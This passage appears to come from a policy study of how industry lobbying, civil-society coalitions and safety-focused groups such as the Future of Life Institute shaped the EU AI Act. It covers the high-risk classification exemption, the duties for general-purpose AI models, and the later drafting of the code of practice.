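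The coalition also wanted public interest organisations to be able to complain and to represent the people harmed, and it reports that it got neither. But the Act lets "any natural or legal person" complain, which includes an incorporated charity. The gap is in representation. According to Day and colleagues, an organisation can act for a group of people harmed by credit scoring, because consumer law allows it, but not for protesters whom the police have identified by facial recognition.

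People can use a right to an explanation only if they know that an AI system was involved. Parliament wanted deployers to tell people that they were subject to a high-risk system, what it was for, what type of decision it made, and that they could ask for an explanation. The final article requires only the first. The others appear in a recital, which creates no duty.

Parliament's text also obliged employers to consult workers' representatives before using a high-risk system, "with a view to reaching an agreement". By November 2023 the draft only obliged employers to inform them. Negotiators made the same change to the impact assessments, keeping the duty to inform and deleting the duty to consult. An employer can inform representatives by letter, whereas consultation gives them a chance to delay or change the purchase.

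### Energy reporting

In spring 2023, Euractiv's *MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act* reported that high-risk systems would have to keep records of their environmental footprint and that foundation models would have to meet European environmental standards. Companies resisted the reporting rules for foundation models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft asked negotiators to focus on "energy efficiency" instead of "environmental impact", and Google and Meta objected too.

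The final Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document the models' energy consumption, and the Commission must develop a way to measure it. Standards bodies must write procedures for using resources efficiently, which should cover some high-risk systems. The coalition wanted figures to be public, but providers only have to give their documentation to the AI Office and national authorities on request. They do not have to report water or mineral use.

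Negotiators removed the environment from most other parts of the text. Parliament had included it in impact assessments and made it a reason to class some infrastructure systems as high-risk. In January 2024 the presidency assured the ambassadors that, after a general statement in Article 1, the text referred only to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, as the Council had wanted. The wording of the surviving duty is closer to Microsoft's than to Parliament's, but the governments' own preference is enough to explain that. Campaigners can take some of the credit for the duty, as can the researchers who had been asking for the same figures.

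### How the exemption works

Apart from energy reporting and complaints, the new duties apply only to high-risk systems, and the provider is the first to decide whether its system is one. For a system with a use in one of the listed areas, Article 6 works as follows:

1. The system is high-risk by default.
2. If it profiles people, it stays high-risk whatever else it does. Profiling means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for example their reliability or performance at work.
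3. If it does not profile people, the provider checks whether it is meant to do one of four limited jobs: a narrow procedural task; improving the result of work that a human has already completed; detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a human properly reviews it; or preparing for an assessment in one of the listed areas.
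4. If one of the four applies, the provider can treat the system as posing no significant risk. It must write down its reasoning before selling the system, enter the system in the EU database, and show the reasoning to the authorities if they ask.
5. The authorities can check the classification afterwards and make the provider comply if it was wrong.

A program that ranks job applicants profiles them, so it is always high-risk, while one that only converts their CVs into a common layout performs a narrow procedural task and can be exempt. Programs between these two are harder to classify, such as one that summarises each application for a recruiter. Its provider could call this preparation, but the recruiter may read only the summary.

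Day and colleagues stress that a provider's decision to exempt its system also relieves the deployer of some duties. The organisation that buys the system then has no duty to carry out an impact assessment or explain its decisions. A job applicant could look up the provider's entry in the database only if she knew which product the employer used.

### From automatic classification to self-assessment

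| Version | When a system in a listed area is not high-risk | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Never | Nothing to decide |
| Council, 2022 | Its output is "purely accessory" to a decision and so unlikely to cause significant risk | Judge this itself, under detailed rules from the Commission |
| Parliament, 2023 | It poses no "significant risk" of harm | Notify an authority, which has three months to object |
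| Final Act, 2024 | It does one of four limited jobs and does not profile people | Document its reasoning and register the system |

Companies had long wanted flexibility. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Uber told the Commission that it was "problematic" to class all AI used in employment as high-risk instead of judging case by case. Snap objected to the high-risk label for biometric categorisation, and Spotify was worried about the high-risk categories in general. Microsoft welcomed the exemption that Parliament introduced but wanted it to go further. It argued that authorities lacked the staff to handle notifications, so companies should assess their systems internally and show the result on request.

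In September 2023, Amnesty International published *EU legislators must close dangerous loophole in AI Act* (2023), signed by 118 organisations including BEUC, EDRi and Access Now. The signatories asked legislators to restore the Commission's wording, arguing that the changed text would let companies decide whether the law applied to them. They predicted legal uncertainty, different interpretations from country to country, and an advantage for unscrupulous developers over responsible ones. They also said authorities lacked the resources to monitor companies' self-assessments, a shortage Microsoft had cited to argue for less supervision.

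More than 60 organisations repeated the demand in an open letter, which Agence Europe's *AI Act, some sixty organisations call for mandatory impact assessments* dates to 28 September. According to the summary in Liberties' *Civil Society Calls on EU Legislators to Ensure the AI Act Protects*, the letter also called for impact assessments by "all deployers of high-risk AI technologies".

By then the Commission had given up its own rule. During the trilogues it offered a compromise that would exempt a system from the high-risk class if the provider judged that it met one of three conditions. In the version described in the presidency's note of 25 September, systems in the listed areas would be high-risk unless the provider documented and registered an exception, and authorities could make random checks. The presidency wrote that the remaining disagreement was over Parliament's wish to change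 the conditions to give providers more flexibility. Parliament had supported the rights groups on almost everything else, but here it was asking for a looser exemption than the one the governments were considering.

The trilogue of 2 and 3 October did not settle the high-risk exemption. On 13 October, Parliament's lawyers criticised the compromise because it "leaves wide room to producers to decide autonomously" whether their systems are high-risk. They thought this conflicted with the Act's general aim. Campaigners and journalists called the criticism a legal opinion. *The EU Parliament's legal office opinion on high-risk classification 'filters'* (Schmalenberger, 2023) records that when a member of the public asked for a copy, Parliament replied that its Legal Service had issued only an informal "non-paper", not a formal opinion. Parliament published the paper, but negotiators were free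 to ignore it. The leading MEPs kept the conditions in a revised draft, according to Digital Watch's *EU's AI Act*, and the two sides agreed on the mechanism on 24 October.

The text changed in those weeks, and by late November it had four conditions instead of three, which suited Parliament's wish for flexibility. It also contained the limit for profiling, which was in neither the Council's 2022 text nor Parliament's 2023 text. The timing suggests that the lawyers or the 118 organisations may have prompted that limit, but it could also have come from ordinary bargaining.

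The coalition's charge that industry lobbying produced the exemption fits the sequence of events. Companies asked for flexibility, the Parliament and the Council both provided it, and the final rule on documents closely matches Microsoft's request. But nobody has produced testimony or copied wording that links the lobbying to the exemption, and governments that wanted an AI industry had their own reasons to narrow the high-risk class. By the standard applied to the campaigners' gains, lobbying counts as one of several causes. The campaigners lost on this point, since the text moved away from what they asked for.

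### The case for sparing low-risk systems

The listed areas are broad, and the 2021 rule applied regardless of what a system did within them. Software that sorts incoming forms at a welfare office, or corrects the grammar of a letter an official has written, would have had to meet the same requirements as software that decides who gets the benefit. The requirements would have burdened small firms most, and authorities would have had to supervise many harmless products with the same few inspectors.

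The final exemption is also tighter in some ways than either legislator's version. Its four conditions are specific enough for an inspector to test, whereas the Council's "purely accessory" and Parliament's "significant risk" are vague. Exempt systems must be registered, which the Council's exemption did not require. The Commission can delete a condition if evidence shows that it weakens protection, and its amendments may not lower protection overall. Negotiators also removed an exception that governments had wanted for small companies' credit-scoring and insurance systems because, as the presidency conceded, the harm does not depend on company size.

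But legislators could have exempted harmless systems without letting providers judge their own products. Both the Council and Parliament had proposed letting the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list. Under Parliament's notification procedure, an official would have looked at each claim before or soon after the product went on sale, and firms that misclassified a system and sold it too early would have faced fines. Negotiators replaced this procedure with checks that authorities can choose whether to carry out. The objection that authorities could not have coped with the notifications is serious, but it also applies to the later checks.

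Which systems are exempt now depends largely on how regulators interpret the four conditions. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission missed its deadline of 2 February 2026 for guidelines on classification and published a draft only in May. According to the law firm Freshfields, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class under the draft, but it may help a provider argue that one of the conditions applies. A provider selling the summarising program to recruiters is likely to make that argument.

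### Why the duties survived and the rule did not

Cost explains part of the difference. Public bodies must do most of the impact assessments and all of the registration of use, and the governments cut the assessments down until they cost little. Deployers have to explain a decision only when somebody asks. Only a few model developers have to report energy use. But the classification rule determined whether a provider in any of eight areas had to meet all the high-risk requirements, so a company could gain more from one sentence in Article 6 than from defeating all the new duties together.

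It mattered even more who was defending the text. To win a new duty, the groups needed one institution to write it into its position and insist on it, as Parliament did for impact assessments. The presidency concluded that the governments would have to accept some version. Keeping the classification rule required somebody in the trilogue to refuse any change, but Parliament and the Council had both adopted exemptions before the trilogues began, and the Commission, which had written the rule, proposed the compromise that replaced it. Failed talks would not have preserved the rule either, because there would have been no Act.

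The low visibility of the decision is a weaker explanation, because 118 organisations had publicly objected and the press had reported the lawyers' criticism by the time the three institutions settled the exemption behind closed doors. The exemption was still harder to describe to voters than an impact assessment, since it entered Parliament's text as a condition inside a paragraph on classification. But the publicity came after both legislators had voted for their exemptions, so the groups had to persuade negotiators to abandon their own institutions' positions. Opposition would have had a better chance in Parliament's committees before May 2023, when the rapporteurs still needed votes and could have left the Commission's sentence as it was.

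## Rules for general-purpose AI models

The Commission's 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models, so these rules became stricter during the negotiations, while the high-risk rule began strict and became looser. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained Council minutes showing that the Commission thought even a definition unnecessary, "as only high-risk use is regulated". Under this proposal, a small firm that built a hiring tool on another company's language model would have had to meet all the Act's requirements, while the company that trained the model would have had no duties.

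By 2024 the Act had a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models. Safety-focused groups put most of their effort into it, so it is the best place to judge their influence.

| Date | Text | Duties for the developer of a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposal | None |
| November 2021 | First Council compromise (Slovenian presidency) | None, stated explicitly |
| May 2022 | French presidency text | Most high-risk requirements, if the system could be put to a high-risk use |
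| December 2022 | Council's general approach | Some high-risk requirements, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament's Article 28b | Risk and transparency duties for all foundation models, more for generative ones |
| October 2023 | Tiered plan (Spanish presidency) | Transparency for all, stricter duties for the most capable |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Documentation and copyright duties for most, risk duties for models with systemic risk |

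### How general-purpose AI entered the text

On 30 November 2021, the Council of the EU (2021) discussed its first compromise text, which added an Article 52a. The article put general-purpose AI outside the Act unless somebody used it for a purpose that the Act regulated, in which case that person would count as the provider. *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), by Open Future, a European think tank that works on open source and open data, reprints the reasoning that the Act's duties all depended on a system's "intended purpose", which a system that can do many things does not have.

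The Future of Life Institute had opened a three-person Brussels office in the middle of that year. It opposed the exclusion, arguing that only the developer could fix a flaw in the model itself and that under the exclusion European firms would carry the legal burden for American and Chinese products.

The Institute's president, Max Tegmark, put this to a Parliament hearing on 21 March 2022. *FLI March 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) reports that he asked legislators to make general-purpose systems comply with Article 15 of the draft, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Other speakers agreed that the exclusion was a mistake. Catelijne Muller of the Dutch organisation ALLAI compared the developers to chemical companies, which remain responsible for a substance even when they don't know what customers will use it for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that many AI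 researchers found the exclusion puzzling. Tudorache wanted the Act to have "as few exclusions as possible".

Less than two months later, on 13 May, the French presidency replaced Article 52a with three new articles. Under the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022), the provider of a general-purpose system that might be put to a high-risk use had to manage risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and comply with Article 15. It also had to check its own compliance, keep the documents for ten years, and give firms building on the system the information they needed. The text left out the high-risk requirements on automatic logs and human oversight, which are hard to meet without knowing how the system will be used.

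The French text also exempted small and medium-sized firms from the duties. Other providers were exempt if their instructions excluded all high-risk uses, provided that they did so in good faith and had no reason to expect misuse.

The Institute announced the text under the headline "France backs major FLI position" (Jones, 2022, *FLI May 2022 Newsletter*). France did agree with the Institute, and its text went well beyond the single article Tegmark had asked for. The newsletter contains no sign that the Institute had persuaded the French government. Shortly before the text appeared, the Institute had held a workshop on the subject with Lilian Edwards, a law professor working with the Ada Lovelace Institute, but the audience was parliamentary assistants, who had no part in drafting a Council paper.

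### Industry's answer and the Council's deferral

Technology companies argued that risk comes from how a system is used. In July 2022 Google told the Commission that the French text "completely shifts the burden" to the original developers, and that such systems "are not themselves high-risk". Microsoft wrote to the Czech presidency, which followed the French one, that a developer who doesn't know what a tool is for cannot meet requirements designed for a particular purpose. This is a serious argument, because whether training data represent the right people, for example, depends on whether the system will read medical scans or sort job applications.

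Supporters of rules for general-purpose models replied that some faults are in the model before anyone gives it a purpose. The fullest version of this argument was a policy brief with more than 50 signatories, led by the AI Now Institute, an American research centre, with researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere. The brief argued that firms at the end of the supply chain cannot remove these faults because they lack access to the model and the resources to examine it, and that developers must take responsibility for their choice of data and design. It also objected to letting developers avoid responsibility with a standard disclaimer, which is roughly what the French exclusion clause allowed. Several of the brief's leaders, such as Timnit Gebru, are known for their work on discrimination. On this point they wanted nearly the same thing as the Future of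 Life Institute.

Small firms were divided over the proposals. In September 2022 BSA | The Software Alliance, which Microsoft helped create, circulated a letter urging the EU to reject them. Sebastiano Toffaletti, who heads the European Digital SME Alliance, told Corporate Europe Observatory that he had advised members against signing because excluding the developers would leave small firms with the compliance work. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google, Apple, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, signed the letter. It says its sponsors have no vote on its positions.

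In an unsigned paper for the Czech presidency (a "non-paper") that same month, the US government also called risk-management duties for all general-purpose providers "very burdensome, technically difficult, and in some cases impossible". Google had written in July that some of the requirements would be "difficult or impossible to meet in practice". The similar wording suggests that American officials had listened to American companies, but the words are ordinary enough that the similarity could be a coincidence.

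The general approach of December 2022 kept general-purpose AI in the Act but postponed the decision on how the high-risk requirements should apply to it. The Commission would decide this through an implementing act (a detailed rule that it adopts under powers in the main law) after a consultation and an impact assessment. Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that this would take at least a year and a half. Agence Europe notes that earlier Czech drafts had already contained the deferral. The American paper can be credited with the deferral only if none of those drafts came before September.

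### How participants judged the Institute

At about this time Politico published an article on the Future of Life Institute. According to a summary by the Armenian news site NEWS.am, the Institute had influenced some of the most disputed parts of the Act, Google and Microsoft had lost arguments to it, and most people agreed that it had been effective. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the centre-right negotiator Axel Voss, called its staff "rather pragmatic" and praised their legal and technical expertise, but thought they were sometimes "a bit too worried about technology". Others feared that its interest in unlikely catastrophes would distract from more pressing problems. Some were uneasy about its link to effective altruism, a movement popular with technology billionaires, and its support from Elon Musk.

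Zenner's opinion carries some weight because he worked for a member who was sceptical of heavy duties on these systems. But he praised the Institute's competence without naming a clause it had changed.

Corporate Europe Observatory concluded in early 2023 that the companies had largely succeeded. This seems to contradict Politico's verdict because the two use different starting points. The Institute was winning compared with the exclusion of November 2021, but the companies were winning compared with the French text of May 2022.

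The Institute's methods help explain its reputation. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on an online forum, its EU team says its main aim is to reduce the existential risk from increasingly powerful AI. Its approach to legislators was more practical: it ran a website and a newsletter that explained the AI Act to anyone interested, and it often discussed Europe's position in the world. Future of Life Institute's *FLI November 2022 Newsletter* (2022), for example, announces a paper on the EU's dependence on China and America. A legislator who was not worried about extinction could still support obligations on American developers to protect European firms.

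The Institute also worked on other parts of the Act. The Commission's proposed ban on manipulative AI covered only "subliminal" techniques, and Mark Brakel, the Institute's director of European policy, thought this would create loopholes. By late 2022 Tudorache was pressing for a wider ban, and the final one also covers deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques. The committee amendments may show whether the Institute contributed to this change.

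### Parliament's Article 28b

Members of the European Parliament had already submitted competing amendments on general-purpose AI in June 2022. The Greens and the Left proposed treating any system with undetermined uses as high-risk. The European People's Party wanted a limited assessment covering risk management, data, transparency and robustness. The Liberals wrote that the original providers should "only have to comply with the provisions on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity".

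Tegmark had asked for those requirements three months earlier, at a hearing that the Liberal rapporteur attended. But the phrase is the title of Article 15, so both sides could have taken it from the draft. The Liberals also meant the requirements as an upper limit, and Corporate Europe Observatory reads their amendment as close to the companies' position. A researcher matching demands to texts could count the same sentence as a success for either side.

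The European Conservatives and Reformists, a right-wing group, wanted no duties for general-purpose systems. Their amendment 2284 states that such systems are not subject to the Act "by themselves only". The wording comes from Article 52a of the Slovenian draft, which the French had deleted a month before. The activists behind LobbyPlag looked for copied text of this kind, but here the source was a government's draft.

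By early 2023 the Parliament, too, was thinking of dealing with general-purpose AI separately, but ChatGPT's success made that difficult. In March the rapporteurs proposed classing as high-risk any such system that wrote complex texts without human oversight. Voss objected that this would include many harmless activities. In a meeting with the Commission that month, Microsoft again argued that the rules should deal with risky uses and leave the underlying technology alone. Shortly before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI had told the EU much the same.

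The compromise was Article 28b, which the Parliament adopted in June. It created a category for foundation models, separate from the high-risk class. Providers of these models had to show the authorities how they dealt with reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. The article also referred to the involvement of independent experts. Providers of generative models also had to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

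Both civil society and industry were dissatisfied with the draft rules. Sarah Chander of EDRi said they covered less than Parliament's earlier work on general-purpose systems. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said his company would try to comply but would stop operating in the EU if it could not. He later withdrew the threat. A Stanford University study found that existing providers largely failed to meet the draft requirements, so the rules would evidently have changed what companies did. Many providers did worst on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use.

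The Future of Life Institute supported Article 28b, and in July its *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) asked the trilogue negotiators to extend it to all general-purpose systems. The paper pointed out that the Parliament's definition of a foundation model depended on how a company sold its product. GPT-4 qualified because other firms could build on it, but Anthropic's Claude did not because, according to the paper, customers could then get it only as a finished product. A provider could therefore avoid the duties by not letting other firms build on its model. The paper also warned against leaving the rules to implementing acts, as the Council had proposed.

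### Tiers and the revolt of three governments

At the trilogue of 2 and 3 October 2023, the Commission suggested combining the two positions by requiring all foundation models to follow basic good practice, such as documentation and testing, and placing further obligations, such as outside audits, on some of them. *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (Open Future, 2023) notes that this resembled a policy paper Open Future had published in July. Many others had suggested something similar. In September, Google had told governments that the Act should cover "only the most capable foundation models when they are deployed for high-risk uses", and the Parliament's text already had two levels.

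The Spanish presidency turned the idea into three tiers. *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) is a joint statement by the European AI Forum, Aleph Alpha and two other companies, dated 24 October, the day of the next trilogue. It describes transparency rules for all foundation models in the first tier and additional requirements for "very capable" ones in the second. The third tier covered general-purpose systems used on a very large scale. For the very capable models, negotiators were considering regular checks by outside auditors. The Future Society had warned in a report that developers of these models did not fully understand them and kept racing ahead anyway. It estimated that about ten providers would fall in that group, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

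Google (2023) cautioned negotiators against a framework with many tiers and questioned whether a model's size was a good measure of its risk. It compared the plan to regulating how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. Rights groups, by contrast, thought the Spanish compromise was too weak. AlgorithmWatch complained that it favoured the Council's position and would leave most systems with only basic duties.

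After the October meeting, a deal on tiers seemed close. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023), the Parliament had by then given up its plan to impose the same rules on every foundation model. In early November, Spain added an enforcement system. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the Commission alone would supervise compliance and could demand access to a model. For "high-impact" models, it would also have to arrange adversarial tests, in which experts try to make a model misbehave.

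Then France, Germany and Italy objected to any binding rules for foundation models, and the Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* describes governments looking for a way out of the deadlock. According to a survey by Stanford CRFM (2023), the university's research centre on foundation models, on 1 December the three governments wanted "mandatory self-regulation", the Commission and Spain wanted two tiers, and the Parliament insisted on requirements. The ambassadors discussed the subject again that day, and Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reports that the three governments still did not support the Spanish approach. The final trilogue began five days later.

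### What developers must do

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* traces much of the final chapter's substance to the Parliament and its structure to the Council. It also identifies elements borrowed from the EU's two laws on online platforms, one of which already required the largest platforms to address systemic risks.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, every provider of a general-purpose model must do four things:

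- document the model, including how it trained and tested it, and give this to the authorities on request;
- give firms that build on the model enough information to understand its limits and meet their own duties;
- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respecting owners who have opted out of having their work used;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content.

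The first two duties don't apply to open-source models whose internal values, or weights, anyone can download, unless the model has systemic risk. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists further duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. They must also evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and protect it against theft and attack. All these duties took effect on 2 August 2025.

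A model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 51 of the Act allows this to be established through technical evaluation, such as benchmarks, or by a decision of the European Commission, which may follow an alert from its scientific panel. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act also presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

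A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need 10^10 seconds, or about 317 years, to reach the threshold. Ten thousand such chips working together would need less than 12 days. Only organisations that can pay for thousands of chips reach the threshold, and Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that GPT-4 was the only system that did.

Google's complaint about size was partly fair, because computing power measures what went into a model, and a smaller model could be dangerous too. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, even though its training took only 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Act allows this, since the threshold mainly decides who must do safety tests by default.

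*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) points out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the standard rises as models improve. It also reads the Act as requiring a model to pose a systemic risk as well as have these capabilities, which would give a provider above the threshold another argument against being classified as a systemic risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on companies' own figures for computing power. It also cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10^26 operations, which would exempt a model trained on 5 × 10^25 unless the Commission designated it. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, so lobbyists can still try to influence it.

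### ChatGPT, small firms and convinced legislators

ChatGPT's release cannot explain the whole chapter on general-purpose AI models. The French text and Tegmark's appearance in the Parliament both came more than six months before the release, and the ambassadors approved the draft containing the Council's deferral twelve days before it.

ChatGPT's release probably determined how much regulation of general-purpose models stayed in the Act. Parliament and the Council were both preparing to postpone the issue, and the Council had formally done so, but postponement would have looked absurd after the release. Without ChatGPT, the Act would likely have only required the Commission to address the issue later, which was far less than the safety-focused groups wanted.

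The influence of small firms may also explain the rules. These firms had a direct interest in making large developers share the work, as the Digital SME Alliance said. The French recital's phrase "a fair sharing of responsibilities along the AI value chain" could reflect either the small firms' arguments or the Institute's, since the two had converged. The French exemption for small developers suggests the firms' influence, because a group worried about dangerous models had no reason to ask for it.

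Two of the four duties for all providers concern copyright or training content, but the Institute's recommendations of July 2023 don't mention the subject. Google, Microsoft and Meta all tried to remove the disclosure duty. Publishers, authors and artists had the most to gain from it, and some of them were already suing the companies. They and the legislators who sympathised with them, rather than safety-focused groups, must have secured these clauses.

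The legislators' own views are the hardest cause to separate from the Institute's influence. Tudorache spoke against exclusions at the same hearing where Tegmark asked for their removal, and a newsletter that reports both remarks can't show which man influenced the other. The Greens and the Left went further than the Institute in June 2022, apparently without its help.

On the three-grade scale used for the accessibility clause and the bans, the inclusion of general-purpose AI counts as a **shared cause**. The Institute's claim is stronger than that label suggests, because it asked for the inclusion before the subject was popular, and participants noticed. The grade would rise to probable influence if someone who drafted the French text remembered using the Institute's arguments.

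The Institute's later demands are a fairer test, because it set them out after the Parliament's vote in a paper with draft wording.

| Demand, July 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|
| One category for foundation models, generative AI and other general-purpose systems | Mostly met: a single category of "general-purpose AI models" |
| No escape by declaring high-risk uses forbidden | Met for models, whose duties don't depend on declared uses |
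| A new EU agency, the AI Office | Partly met: an office inside the Commission |
| Assessment by an independent body | Not met |
| Checks by providers on who their customers are and what they do | Not met |

The first three demands also suited one of the institutions. The Council already used one broad category, and Spain wanted central enforcement. A later Council note says that if governments accepted the new rules for models, an AI Office would be needed to supervise them. The two demands that failed would have burdened developers most. OpenAI favoured customer checks and Microsoft had proposed a version of them, according to Brakel and Uuk, but this support was apparently not enough to get the checks into the law.

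The Institute faced organised opposition on independent assessment. Microsoft asked governments to remove the references to independent experts. In August 2023 the US government sent another non-paper with "suggested edits", one of which said that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent. The final Act requires neither independent experts nor outside assessors, which is close to what Microsoft requested. The three European governments were pushing in the same direction, so this outcome also has several possible causes.

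### ControlAI's claim

In November and December 2023, ControlAI campaigned against what it called an eleventh-hour attempt to exempt the most powerful models. ControlAI's *Campaign against exemptions for Foundation Models in the EU AI Act* reports that the campaign drew media and public attention to the attempt and "[d]efeated exemption for foundation models in the final EU AI Act".

The three governments did try to exempt general-purpose models, although they would not have called it that. Their "mandatory self-regulation" would have left developers to write the rules. The final Act does impose binding duties, but the claim that the campaign caused this is much less well supported.

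When the campaign started, the Commission, the Spanish presidency and the Parliament already supported binding rules for the most capable models. The Parliament's negotiators had shown that they would walk out of talks over the issue, and the law could not pass without the Parliament's approval. France, Germany and Italy have about 47% of the EU's population, but they were one state short of a blocking minority in the Council, so they could delay a deal more easily than prevent one.

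A campaign could still have mattered even then. It might have made a fourth government reluctant to join, or encouraged tired negotiators to hold out on this subject while they gave way on surveillance. But ControlAI's page doesn't identify any government, negotiator or clause that the campaign affected, and other groups and many researchers were protesting at the same time. The campaign should therefore be graded as a shared cause, with the Parliament's refusal as the main cause. ControlAI would have a stronger case if a member of the Parliament's team said that public pressure had kept the subject off the list of possible concessions.

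### Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha

The French government proposed duties on developers in 2022 and opposed them in 2023. It was speaking for all member governments in 2022 as president of the Council, so that year's text may not have been its own preference. But Cédric O, then the French minister for digital affairs, said in 2022 that "we need more regulation", even if that meant rules that differed from America's.

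The founding of Mistral AI in April 2023 gave France a company to protect. O became its adviser, shareholder and chief lobbyist. In June he helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Parliament's text would endanger Europe's competitiveness. Social Europe reports that Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer, with O in charge of EU relations. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Mistral's representatives had by then met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission department responsible for the Act. French senators criticised O's position because the French transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government.

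In Germany, Aleph Alpha used its meetings with ministers to argue that the EU should regulate applications rather than models. LobbyControl, which obtained the company's papers, says the government took up this argument. In October, after French, German and Italian officials had met industry representatives, the economy minister Robert Habeck called for "innovation-friendly regulation on AI, including general purpose AI".

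Corporate Europe Observatory and its partners, LobbyControl and the French Observatoire des Multinationales, conclude that the two start-ups and the large American companies together captured the process. Wang (2025) reaches a related conclusion in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University that uses process tracing and compares rival explanations to follow the rules from June 2022 to December 2023. Wang asks why legislators resisted the large multinationals and then gave way within six months, and argues that local firms had three advantages: direct access to their own governments, technical information that officials found more credible, and a shared wish for Europe to control its own technology.

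Google had far more money and meetings than Mistral, and its argument about regulating uses dated from 2022. But Habeck could repeat that argument in the name of a German company without appearing to serve an American one, an advantage that spending figures don't show. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi noted that many people involved in the talks saw the large companies lobby less towards the end, since Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for them. When Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral in February 2024, Green MEPs asked the Commission to examine whether the start-up had been a front. Nobody has shown that the two companies had already agreed on the deal during the negotiations.

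The weak point in Wang's account is its assumption that legislators stood firm until June 2023. The Council had already deferred the rules in December 2022, and the Parliament had dropped the high-risk label for general-purpose systems before it voted. His study also begins just after the French text of May 2022, so it misses the largest change in favour of regulation and the strongest evidence that France changed its position.

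The timing also limits how much the start-ups can have won in the last weeks. The Parliament had accepted tiers by 24 October, before the three governments openly revolted. Compared with the October plan, the final deal lacks the tier for very widely used systems and the outside auditors. That is a real loss for the safety-focused groups, but the three governments were asking for much more. The start-ups may have had more effect between June and October, when governments were deciding whether they could accept Article 28b at all. Several governments would probably have wanted a European champion even if no founder had lobbied them.

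Both companies were content with the result. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, called the Act "perfectly manageable", and Jonas Andrulis of Aleph Alpha praised "significant improvements on the finish line". These remarks are poor evidence of the companies' influence, since both men had investors to reassure.

### Who gained, against which starting point

Corporate Europe Observatory wrote in March 2024 that the final deal had deleted most of the Parliament's binding obligations. ControlAI described the same deal as a victory over the companies. Both descriptions are defensible because, again, each compares the deal with a different baseline. The Commission's proposal had no rules for these models, so the Parliament's version is the useful second baseline.

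| | Compared with no rules | Compared with the Parliament's version |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused groups | Large gain: binding duties for the most powerful models and an office to enforce them | Mixed: central enforcement, but no independent experts and no risk duties for most models |
| Rights groups | Some gain: documentation and a public summary of training content | Loss: most developers no longer have to examine risks to fundamental rights |
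| Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI | Loss: the heaviest duties are aimed at them, and the copyright rules survived | Gain: no compulsory outside checks, lighter duties for their smaller models |
| Mistral AI, Aleph Alpha | Small loss: paperwork and copyright duties | Large gain: no risk duties below the threshold, and lighter paperwork for open models |
| Small firms building on others' models | Gain: a right to information from most developers | Little change |

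Safety-focused groups did better than rights groups here partly because the final structure suited their main concern, a few very large models. The Commission, Spain, and eventually France and Germany could accept a rule confined to those models. Rights groups were worried about ordinary models in everyday use, such as the one inside a recruiter's software. Duties on those models would have applied to Mistral and Aleph Alpha as well as Google, which the three governments would not accept.

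## Checking whether the gains lasted after adoption

The chapter on general-purpose models requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but it does not specify which risks they have to test for, or how. The requirements for high-risk systems are just as general. Experts, officials and companies worked on the details after 2024, in a code of practice and in technical standards, and in 2026 legislators amended the Act itself. A group that had won a clause in December 2023 could still lose most of the clause's effect at any of these points.

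The tests used for the original negotiations also work after adoption. The baseline is now the Act as published in July 2024, so a group that keeps what it won has prevented a loss.

### Who could speak on the code of practice

The code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while those that refuse must show this some other way. Kroet reports in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the Commission appointed thirteen experts to start writing the code in September 2024 and that some 1,000 participants could comment.

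The fullest account of the drafting is Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with LobbyControl that covers the first three drafts and draws on interviews and confidential lobby papers. The AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations but invited only model developers to separate workshops with the experts chairing the working groups. Fifteen US firms, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Amazon, made up nearly half of the guest list, which also included Mistral AI.

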